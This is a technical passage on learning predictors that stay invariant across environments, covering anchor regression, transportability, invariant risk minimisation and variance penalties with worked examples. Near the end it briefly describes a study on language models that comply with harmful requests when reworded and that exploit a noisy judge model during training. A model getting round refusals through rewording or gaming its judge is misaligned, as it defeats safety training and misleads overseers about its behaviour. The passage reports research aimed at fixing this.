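NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so real problems may be easier. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) applies mathematical optimisation to the search for invariant predictors. It also surveys competing methods, including Causal Dantzig, which estimates causal coefficients without testing subsets but assumes that the environments differ only by additive interventions.

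Gu and colleagues propose a relaxation of their own. They fit one regression to the pooled data but charge a penalty for relying on features whose relation to $Y$ varies:

$$\min_\beta\ \text{average squared error} + \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

In the simplest version, the weight $w_j$ measures how much the best prediction of $Y$ from feature $j$ alone differs between environments. In the running example with both changes, the slope on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments, so its weight is zero. The slope on the reading, $X_2$, falls from 0.952 to 0.882, so $X_2$ is penalized.

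This version needs only one regression per feature in each environment. With a large enough $\gamma$, it recovers the causal coefficients if the parents are uncorrelated in every environment. If they are correlated, a true parent's slope can also vary, and the method then penalizes a real cause. Versions that compute the weights from larger sets of features require more computation but weaker assumptions. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary regression on the pooled data, and intermediate values keep some of the reading's predictive power while limiting how much the model relies on it.

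## Trading accuracy against robustness when shifts are limited

Whether to keep the laboratory reading as a predictor depends on how far the laboratory can drift. Predicting from the parents alone protects against drift of any size, but it discards the information in the reading even if the laboratory barely changes.

### The break-even point

In the running example at $s = 10$, least squares puts a weight of 1/11 on the exposure $X_1$ and 10/11 on the reading $X_2$. Let the noise variance of the reading change from 1 to $v$ after training. The exposure cancels out of the prediction error, which leaves

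$$Y - \hat Y = \frac{N_Y - 10 N_2}{11}, \qquad \text{with mean square } \frac{10 + 100v}{121}.$$

The causal predictor, $\hat Y = X_1$, has an error of 10 whatever $v$ is. It therefore does better only if $v$ exceeds 12, a twelvefold increase in the variance of the instrument's noise. If the instrument instead starts to read too high by a constant $\delta$, the break-even point is $\delta = \sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$, more than three standard deviations of the instrument's noise.

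The reading is still informative at the break-even point. A regression refitted at noise variance $v$ would give the reading a weight of $10/(10+v)$ and have an error of $10v/(10+v)$, which is 5.45 at $v = 12$. If we know only an upper limit on the variance, the regression fitted at that limit has the lowest worst-case error, because more noise always makes a fixed predictor worse. Its weight on the reading approaches zero only as the limit goes to infinity.

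### Anchor regression

Usually nobody knows how large the shifts can be, but the differences between training environments give a rough idea. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) use these differences in *Anchor regression* to decide how much to rely on each feature. An anchor is a variable that influences the system but isn't influenced by it, such as the environment label.

For coefficients $b$, let $\mu_e(b)$ be the mean residual in environment $e$, $\sigma_e^2(b)$ the variance of the residuals around that mean, and $w_e$ the environment's share of the data. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the objective as

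$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the two sums add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At $\gamma = 0$ only variation within environments counts, which is equivalent to first subtracting each environment's mean from every variable. Statisticians call this partialling out the anchor. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the mean residual must approach zero in every environment, and the method becomes instrumental variables regression. An instrument is a variable that affects $Y$ only through the features and shares no hidden causes with it. With enough instruments, this regression recovers the causal coefficients even if a hidden factor affects both the features and $Y$.

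Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with such a hidden factor $H$:

$$X := A + H + N_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + N_Y.$$

The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. Minimising the objective gives $b = 1 + 2/(2+\gamma)$. In a new environment that replaces $A$ with a fixed shift $t$, the squared error is

$$(3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1 + t^2(1-b)^2.$$

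| Method | Coefficient | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1.8$ | Error at $t=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma=0$) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 | 28 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma=\infty$) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient is 1, and it gives the best predictions in the table only at the largest shift.

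If we set $t^2 = \gamma$ in the error formula, we get exactly the objective that anchor regression minimises. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version for linear structural causal models. For any coefficients $b$, the objective equals the largest squared error over all shifts $v$ that satisfy

$$vv^{\mathsf T} \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\mathsf T}]\,M^{\mathsf T},$$

where the matrix $M$ holds the anchor's direct effects on each variable. The condition allows shifts in the directions in which the training environments already differ, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times their typical size. The proof is short because the residual in a linear model is a weighted sum of noise terms and shifts. A shift therefore adds the square of its own weighted sum to the error, and the largest value this can take is the penalty.

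In the running example, suppose that instruments read 1 too high in half of the training hospitals and 1 too low in the other half. Anchor regression then gives a weight of $10/(11+\gamma)$ to the reading and the remaining weight to the exposure. With $\gamma = 11$, its error is 3.2 if the new hospital's instrument is accurate and 5.45 if it is off by $\sqrt{11}$. When the instrument is off by $\sqrt{11}$, the causal predictor and the original two-feature predictor both have an error of 10.

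*Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) states the theorem for random shifts, so it also covers an instrument that becomes noisier. The paper extends the method to outcomes that are ordered categories or are known only to lie within a range, such as survival times in a study that ended early.

Unlike an instrument, an anchor may also affect $Y$ or the hidden factor directly. The causal coefficients then generally cannot be identified, but the bound on the worst-case error still holds. These coefficients may not even be the best ones for prediction. In the earlier example, poverty $H$ raises both exposure and severity. Suppose that a new region is poorer by $t$. Predicting with the causal slope of 1 gives an error of $2 + t^2$, while the confounded slope of 1.5 gives $1.5 + 0.25t^2$, which is lower for every $t$. The confounded slope gives a lower error because high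 exposure is evidence of poverty, which also raises severity.

Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of shift that occur in training. If every training hospital uses the same instrument, no value of $\gamma$ protects against a different instrument. Rare shifts are also a problem because the penalty averages over environments. Londschien gives an example in which 90% of the data come from environments shifted by 1 in one direction and 10% from environments shifted by 3 in another. Covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma \ge 10$, which also protects against shifts of up to 3 in the common direction, even though the training shifts in that direction never exceed 1.

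Londschien addresses this by replacing the average squared mean residual with its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a $\gamma$ of 1 covers the rare shifts. He tried this on predicting New York taxi fares, training on six million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones while leaving the average error about the same.

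Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult in practice. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. A version based on decision trees reduced the squared error in predicting a marker of kidney function by about 1% on four of the databases and by about 3% on data from a Chinese children's hospital, which differed most from the others. These gains depend on a suitable $\gamma$. Cross-validation that held out one database at a time typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most dissimilar hospitals.

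### Marking which mechanisms may change

Background knowledge can also limit which mechanisms change. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) record this knowledge in a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes pointing to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between two populations. These nodes play the same role as the environment variable $E$ introduced earlier. Each missing arrow from an extra node to a variable represents the assumption that the variable's mechanism is identical in both populations.

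Pearl and Bareinboim use these diagrams to study transportability, which is the question of whether an experimental result from one population can be carried over to another where only observational data are available. Suppose a drug raises a health score by 10 points in young patients and by 2 in old ones. A trial with equal numbers of each finds an average effect of 6. If the target population differs only in age and a quarter of it is young, the effect there is $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 2 = 4$. In general, with stars for the target population and $z$ for age,

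$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The trial supplies the first factor and a survey of the target population supplies the second.

Reweighting like this can also be a mistake. In another example from *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), age is unrecorded and $Z$ is only a proxy for it. The two populations have the same age distribution but differ in how $Z$ depends on age. A difference in $Z$ then does not indicate a difference in who will benefit, so the trial's result applies unchanged. $Z$ is a collider between age and the selection node, so the analyst should not condition on it.

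The general test uses the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. An effect is transportable if these rules can turn it into an expression in which the selection variables appear only in terms without a $do$, because observational data from the target population are enough to estimate those terms. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes this criterion as complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. However, the standard setting assumes that both populations have the same variables and graph, and that the analyst knows which mechanisms differ.

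Prediction only requires a set of features that d-separates $Y$ from the selection node. If there are no hidden common causes and the mechanism of $Y$ is stable, the parents of $Y$ always qualify, and so does the larger set of all features except the shifted effects of $Y$ and their descendants. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) calls this larger set the stable blanket. In the running example, it includes the reading only if the laboratory is the same everywhere.

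Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate the benefit with a simplified model of skin cancer. Two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, produce the disease $Y$, which produces two symptoms:

$$Y := C_1 + C_2 + U_Y, \qquad M_1 := Y + U_1, \qquad M_2 := Y + U_2.$$

All noise terms have variance 1. The populations differ in skin tone, which affects how the symptom $M_1$ appears, while $M_2$ works the same way in both. In the target population, both causes and $M_1$ are shifted by $t$.

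A predictor trained on the source population using only the causes has a target error of 1 for any $t$. Adding the stable symptom $M_2$ lowers the error to 1/2, also for any $t$. Using all four features gives an error of $1/3 + t^2/9$, which is the lowest of the three when $t$ is below $\sqrt{3/2} \approx 1.22$. The causes-only predictor is therefore never the best of the three.

Invariant causal prediction, which returns the features common to all invariant sets, does even worse if the source data come from two populations that differ only in $C_1$. It correctly returns $C_1$ as a cause, but a predictor that uses only $C_1$ has an error of $2 + t^2$ because it does not account for the shift in $C_2$.

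### Choosing between predictors with a few labelled samples

Even when the graph is known, the choice between the stable predictor and the one that uses all four features depends on $t$. A few labelled patients from the target population could be enough to make this choice, and Kostin and colleagues work out how many are needed for linear regression. Suppose there are $n$ labelled target samples and $M$ candidate predictors, each trained on plentiful source data using a different set of features. A candidate's margin $\Delta$ is its target error minus that of the best candidate.

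They give a procedure that matches the best candidate, with high probability, if every other candidate has a margin of at least order $(\log M)/n$. The procedure also requires the best candidate to be close to the best linear predictor for the target, relative to the margins, and a minimum number of target samples roughly proportional to the number of features $d$. That minimum does not depend on the accuracy sought, whereas a regression trained on target data alone needs about $d/\epsilon$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error.

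The obvious alternative is to pick the candidate with the lowest average error on the target samples. Each average fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the standard guarantee requires a margin of order $\sqrt{(\log M)/n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 samples would be enough to detect a margin of 0.1 under this guarantee and 0.01 under the faster one.

The smaller margin is enough because similar predictors make similar errors on the same patients. If the best candidate is nearly optimal, a rival with margin $\Delta$ typically makes predictions that differ from the best candidate's by about $\sqrt\Delta$. The gap between their average errors then fluctuates by only about $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ once $\Delta$ exceeds $1/n$. More candidates mean more chances of a misleading fluctuation, which increases the required margin by a factor of $\log M$.

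The procedure splits the target samples in half. On one half, it fits an ordinary regression and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the regression's. If no candidates are left, it returns that regression, so the result is never much worse than ignoring the source data. On the other half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those too far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes. The $M$ in the final bound counts only the candidates left after the comparison with the target regression, which may be far fewer than at the start.

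No algorithm can reliably achieve the best possible error when the margin $\Delta$ is much smaller than $1/n$. Kostin and colleagues prove this for two candidates, even with unlimited source data. If $n$ is below a constant times $1/\Delta$, then for any algorithm there are populations on which its error exceeds the best possible by at least $\Delta/8$, with a probability that does not shrink as $\Delta$ does. If the algorithm must pick one of the two candidates, the excess can be the full margin $\Delta$. Two target populations can favour different candidates and still be nearly indistinguishable, because each sample provides only about $\Delta$ worth of evidence. It is not known whether the factor $\log M$ is necessary for larger collections.

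Large shifts make the choice easier. Kostin and colleagues show that, for almost all linear models with additive shifts, the error of every candidate that fails the d-separation test grows in proportion to $t^2$, while the errors of the others stay constant. In the skin-cancer model, the errors of the stable predictor and the one that uses all four features differ by $|t^2/9 - 1/6|$. Near $t = 1.22$ it is hard to tell which predictor is better, but choosing the worse one barely increases the error.

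In simulations of this model, the procedure performed worst at medium shifts. With four labelled samples, its error there was higher than the stable predictor's, and starting with more candidates increased it further. Using eight samples narrowed the gap. At large shifts, the procedure reached the stable predictor's error of 1/2 even when it started from all 16 subsets of the features, with no causal knowledge.

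Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on the light tunnel, a laboratory device in which light from a controllable source passes through polarisers to sensors. Its physics is well understood, so the causal graph is known. With few labelled samples from a new setting, the procedure had a lower error than anchor regression, invariant causal prediction or the model trained on pooled source data. On gene-expression data, invariant causal prediction accepted no feature sets, so the procedure had to start from all 512 subsets of nine genes.

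With enough target data, the source data become unnecessary. In the intensive-care study, Londschien and colleagues found that the external model was best with very few local patients, refitting it was best with somewhat more, and a purely local model was best with many. For the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external model.

### When the mechanism of Y changes

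The stable blanket is useless if the mechanism of $Y$ changes. Goddard and Xiang (2026) show in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* that a stable effect of $Y$ can then reveal how $Y$ has changed, without labels from the new environment.

Suppose that $Y$ is now simply whether a patient is ill, and that a new strain has changed how the risk depends on exposure. Among patients with a certain exposure, the laboratory reading averages 10 for the ill and 2 for the healthy, in every hospital. If the average reading at this exposure in the new hospital is 4, a quarter of these patients must be ill, since $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 2 = 4$. In general, if $g_1(x)$ and $g_0(x)$ are the average readings of ill and healthy patients with exposure $x$, then

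$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x] - g_0(x)}{g_1(x) - g_0(x)}.$$

We can estimate $g_1$ and $g_0$ from labelled training data, and $\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid x]$ from unlabelled data from the new hospital. The formula fails if illness does not change the average reading, because the denominator is zero. It also uses only average readings, so a patient's own reading does not affect their predicted risk.

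With $L$ classes there are $L$ unknown probabilities that sum to one, so the method generally needs $L - 1$ effects of $Y$ with stable mechanisms. If there are fewer, Goddard and Xiang assume a logistic form for the probabilities and look for the best fit, which they describe as a heuristic. A hidden cause of $Y$ is a problem only if it also influences the effects being used.

The analyst does not need to know which effects are stable. The algorithm tries different combinations of features and effects, estimates the error of each in the new environment, and adds a penalty if the average residuals of the effects differ between training environments. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so for larger problems the algorithm can try only some of them.

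Goddard and Xiang simulated a two-class problem in which the mechanism of $Y$ changed drastically between training and testing. Their method classified about 95% of cases correctly, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for stabilised regression, which assumes a stable mechanism for $Y$.

They also used the light tunnel, where the task was to infer whether the green component of the light source was low, medium or high. Each environment restricted the brightness to a different range, and the algorithm trained on two environments and was tested on the third. The neural-network version of their method had the highest accuracy in all three test environments. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network reached at most about 50% accuracy when the test brightness range was low or high, and about 25% when it was medium.

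Goddard and Xiang chose these interventions because they change the light source without changing the mechanisms by which it acts, so the experiment satisfies the method's main assumption by design. In a hospital, a new strain could also change how the illness affects the reading, and the estimated risks would then be wrong. Without labels from the new hospital, this error could go unnoticed.

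## Learning an invariant representation with a neural network

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression work with predefined features, such as an exposure or a laboratory reading. In a photograph, the features are pixels. A pixel that falls on a cow's ear in one picture may fall on grass in the next, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relations hold between the objects photographed, and that pixels only record those objects. Searching every subset of pixels would also be infeasible, because a 14 × 14 image with two colour channels has 392 inputs and therefore $2^{392}$ subsets.

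Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns new features. A network computes a representation $\Phi(x)$ of the input, and a classifier $w$ turns the representation into a prediction. The representation must allow a single $w$ to be optimal in every training environment. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the optimal classifier is a conditional mean, so the requirement amounts to

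$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two training environments and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Unlike invariant causal prediction, this lets the noise in $Y$ vary.

An invariant predictor is not always the best one for new environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, show that it is best if every possible environment has a modified version, also possible, in which the invariant features carry all the information about $Y$. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the same wind and light in a studio with an empty background, where only the animal's appearance would be informative. If the possible environments included only natural habitats, the background would always help, and ignoring it would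 reduce accuracy.

### From a two-level problem to IRMv1

Written as an optimisation problem, IRM is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training } e.$$

Each constraint contains its own optimisation problem, so the full problem is impractical to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues make four simplifications to get a usable version.

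They first replace the constraints with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment.

Next, Arjovsky and colleagues restrict $w$ to linear functions and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the least-squares solution for the environment. They do not use the distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier, because that distance can jump abruptly. In the running example, let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and let $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the laboratory reading $X_2$. As $c$ approaches zero, the least-squares coefficient on $cX_2$ grows without limit, so the distance goes to infinity, but at $c = 0$ it drops to zero. Gradient descent would never find such a point. Their measure instead equals $c^2s^2$, where $s$ is the variance of the noise in both $X_1$ and $Y$, and it falls smoothly to its minimum at $c = 0$.

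The third simplification fixes $w$. Halving the representation and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty, so training could drive the penalty toward zero by rescaling alone. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is enough to let $\Phi$ be the prediction itself and fix $w$ at 1.

Finally, they observe that the violation is then proportional to the derivative of the error with respect to $w$, which exists for other losses too. This gives the practical objective, IRMv1:

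$$\min_\Phi \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left| \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right|^2.$$

The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error there.

### The penalty in the running example

For the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ and squared error, half the derivative is

$$\big[(a+b)(a+b-1) + b(b-1)\big]\,s + b^2.$$

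The training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. A straight line in $s$ that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero. That leaves $b = 0$ with $a = 0$ or $a = 1$.

| Predictor | Derivative, $s=10$ | Derivative, $s=20$ | Penalty | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| ERM: $0.0625X_1 + 0.9375X_2$ | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
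| $X_2$ | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Of the two predictors with zero penalty, the causal one has the lower error, so the constrained problem correctly gives the causal predictor as its solution. The two derivatives for ERM cancel because ERM minimises the total error. However, scaling its predictions down would reduce the error in the first environment, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second.

At any finite $\lambda$, the minimum of IRMv1 trades off prediction error against the invariance penalty. The causal predictor has a lower objective than the ERM solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 41, but other weightings of the exposure and the reading have a lower objective than both. Even at $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the best predictor gives the reading a weight of about 0.12. When the exposure's weight is adjusted to match, the penalty grows only as the fourth power of the reading's weight $b$,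 and cutting $b$ tenfold takes a $\lambda$ about a thousand times larger.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They assigned each image a colour, red or green, according to its final label, then flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

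The digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
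| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ERM network relied mainly on colour and did far worse than chance when the correlation reversed. IRMv1 came within about six points of a network that received no colour information.

However, the comparison gave IRMv1 an unfair advantage. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings for IRMv1. When Kamath and colleagues reran both methods with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM. But choosing among the networks by their performance on the training environments would have selected one notably worse than always predicting zero.

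### A predictor that passes the test but uses colour

IRMv1 can also fail with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, the digit class and the colour, each of which equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) unless it is flipped. With the original flip rates, the ideal problem and IRMv1, its practical relaxation, have the same solution. Their solutions differ if the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time and the colour disagrees with it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

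The table gives each predictor's output when the digit bit is $+1$, followed by its loss (half the squared error). Flipping the sign of both bits flips the sign of the output. "Practical IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

| Predictor | Colour $+1$ | Colour $-1$ | Loss, colour flips 20% | 25% | 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
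| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Practical IRM depends on colour more than ERM does, and raising $\lambda$ makes IRMv1 depend on it more. To see why, let $p$ and $q$ be the outputs in the two colour columns and $\beta$ the rate at which colour flips. The derivative in the penalty is zero when

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,p^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,q^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,p + (\beta - 0.1)\,q.$$

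Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so if it holds at two flip rates, it holds at all of them, and adding environments does not rule out any more solutions. One family of solutions has $p = q$, with both equal to 0 or 0.8. The other has $p + q = 1.25$ and includes the predictor in the last row. That predictor satisfies the equation because $w$ is fixed as a single number. An unrestricted classifier could treat the outputs 0.96 and 0.29 separately, and it would need different corrections in different environments.

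The second family exists only when the rate of digit errors is below about 14.6%, as solving the same equations for a general rate shows. Colored MNIST has a rate of 25%, so this failure could not have appeared in the original experiment. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the lower rate, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. ERM's advantage was clearer with an architecture that processed digit and colour separately.

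The ideal version of IRM has problems of its own. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors, one with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and one with a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies by environment. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second, even though its worst-case loss is higher. Sampling noise is a more common problem, because hardly any predictor satisfies the constraints exactly in a finite sample. Shifting the flip rates of three training environments by half a percentage point or less left practical IRM with the constant prediction of zero.

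### How many environments are enough

The running example needed two environments. For the general linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues assume that $Y$ depends linearly on hidden variables $Z_1$, with noise independent of them, and that the $d$ observed features are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$. The $Z_2$ may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way at all. Suppose a representation of rank $r$, meaning one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of the features, has a common optimal classifier in more than

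$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments. The theorem states that the predictor is then invariant in all environments, provided that the training environments are not redundant in a certain technical sense. For a linear model on 392 pixel values with $r = 1$, that means more than 783 environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the IRM objective does not control the rank, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the solution. They instead analyse a classification model. Each label comes with invariant features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose average given the label differs between environments. The input is an invertible function of all these features.

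If that function is linear, the threshold is exactly $d_e$ environments. With more than $d_e$, every nontrivial solution that meets the constraints ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer and linearly independent averages, some solution uses the environmental features, meets every constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM then selects the wrong solution even with perfect optimisation.

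This can happen with just two background features. Suppose they average $(3, 1)$ for cows in one country and $(1, 3)$ in another, with the signs reversed for camels and noise of variance 1 in each feature. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries, so a classifier that uses the sum appears invariant. In a third country, where the features average $(-1, -3)$ for cows, the sum averages $-4$ and the classifier tends to mistake cows for camels. Including that country in training would have exposed the problem.

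For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that can fail in new environments, although no feasible number of training samples would reveal this. They draw a ball around each training environment's average, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls and behaves exactly like ERM outside them. With 100 environmental features and balls of a suitable size, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every example falls outside. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies more than about 97% of examples.

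This result shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training a network by gradient descent produces one. It also requires a representation flexible enough to switch rules between regions. Still, it gives reason to doubt that each new environment removes another way of relying on spurious features. Enough training environments to cover the space would rule out the construction, but ERM should also do well with that much coverage.

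### Sample size

With large samples, IRM improves on ERM only if ERM converges to the wrong predictor. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two converge to the same predictor under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes between environments but the mean of $Y$ given all the inputs does not. In this case, they also need nearly the same number of samples for large model classes.

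If some inputs are effects of $Y$ or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased however much data is used. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the ideal predictor with order $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, so halving the distance takes up to sixteen times as much data. The proof assumes that the model class contains the ideal predictor and that the environments are sufficiently varied. The number of environments must also grow as $n^p$ for $n$ features and a polynomial of degree $p$. These assumptions rule out the linear failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe.

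Ahuja and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST for the different cases and trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images. When colour correlated with the label only because of how they had selected the images, which is a covariate shift, neither IRM nor ERM had a clear advantage. IRM did better in the original version, where colour is an effect of the label. When a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM's test error was 45%, barely better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%. Which case applies depends on how the labels came about. Comparisons on more realistic benchmarks have been much less favourable to IRM.

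### Penalising differences in error

A simpler penalty compares errors directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, start from the idea of guarding against the worst mixture of the training environments. They extend it by allowing negative weights in the mixture, which stand for shifts that go further than any seen in training. Their practical version, V-REx, minimises

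$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

As $\beta$ grows, the errors in the training environments must become equal. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that Krueger and colleagues chose the variance because it made the optimisation smoother. They prove that variants of the method can recover the target's causal mechanism. They also aim for robustness to covariate shift, which IRM does not address directly.

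Equal error is a different requirement from a common optimal classifier, and the running example shows how much this can matter. The error of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big]\,s + b^2.$$

The causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily. The only linear predictor with equal errors at $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ is $\hat Y = X_2$, the laboratory reading alone, which has an error of 1 in both. A large $\beta$ therefore selects $X_2$, the feature that the method should discard.

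This happens because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. In the earlier version of the example, where the exposure and the laboratory both become more variable but the noise in $Y$ does not change, only $\hat Y = X_1$ has equal errors across environments, so V-REx finds the causal predictor. Using V-REx therefore requires assuming that the target is about equally hard to predict in every environment. Even under this assumption, the failure results of Rosenfeld and colleagues also apply to V-REx.

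A language model trained to refuse harmful requests may comply when somebody rewords the request. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats each way of presenting the same request as an environment and looks for behaviour that stays the same across environments. A program can check the answers to some presentations, such as multiple-choice questions. For open-ended ones, another model judges the answers, but its judgements are noisy and the model in training can learn to exploit them.

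With two contexts, the V-REx objective based on the average error is

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{(R_1 - R_2)^2}{4}.$$

Let $R_1$ be the error in the reliable context, and suppose it is smaller than $R_2$, the error in the other context. Raising $R_1$ lowers the objective whenever the gap between them is larger than $1/\lambda$. For example, with $\lambda = 5$, $R_1 = 0.1$ and $R_2 = 0.5$, the objective is 0.5. If $R_1$ rises to 0.3 and $R_2$ stays the same, the objective falls to 0.45, even though the model has become worse in the reliable context and no better in the other.

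Wang, Yao and colleagues make the penalty one-sided with anchor invariance regularisation. It penalises the squared gap in error between each open-ended context and the reliable one, but treats the reliable context's error as a constant when computing gradients. The penalty therefore cannot directly increase that error to close the gap, although training on one context can still affect the other indirectly because they share the model's parameters. If an open-ended context scores better than the reliable one, the penalty pushes its score down, on the assumption that the model is exploiting the judge. This is sensible only if the two contexts are about equally difficult.

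They combined the method with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and tested it on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. They report that accuracy across whole groups of related prompts improved by 12.71%, and that consistency on prompts unlike those in training improved by 33.49%.

### Removing a shortcut or only shrinking it

There are now dozens of penalties for encouraging invariance, and it is hard to tell from their formulas how they will behave as their strength increases. In the theory paper *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) address this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. The learned weight on a feature corresponds to the magnetisation, and the strength of the penalty corresponds to the temperature.

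They begin with a tiny two-layer model in which a feature's influence on the prediction is a product of two parameters, $\beta = w\theta$. Let $a$ be the strength of the feature's correlation with the target, $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the environment, $\mu$ the strength of ordinary weight decay and $m$ the curvature of the prediction loss. Adding the penalties $\tfrac12\lambda_2\gamma w^2$ and $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma w^2\theta^2$ leads to a final influence of

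$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

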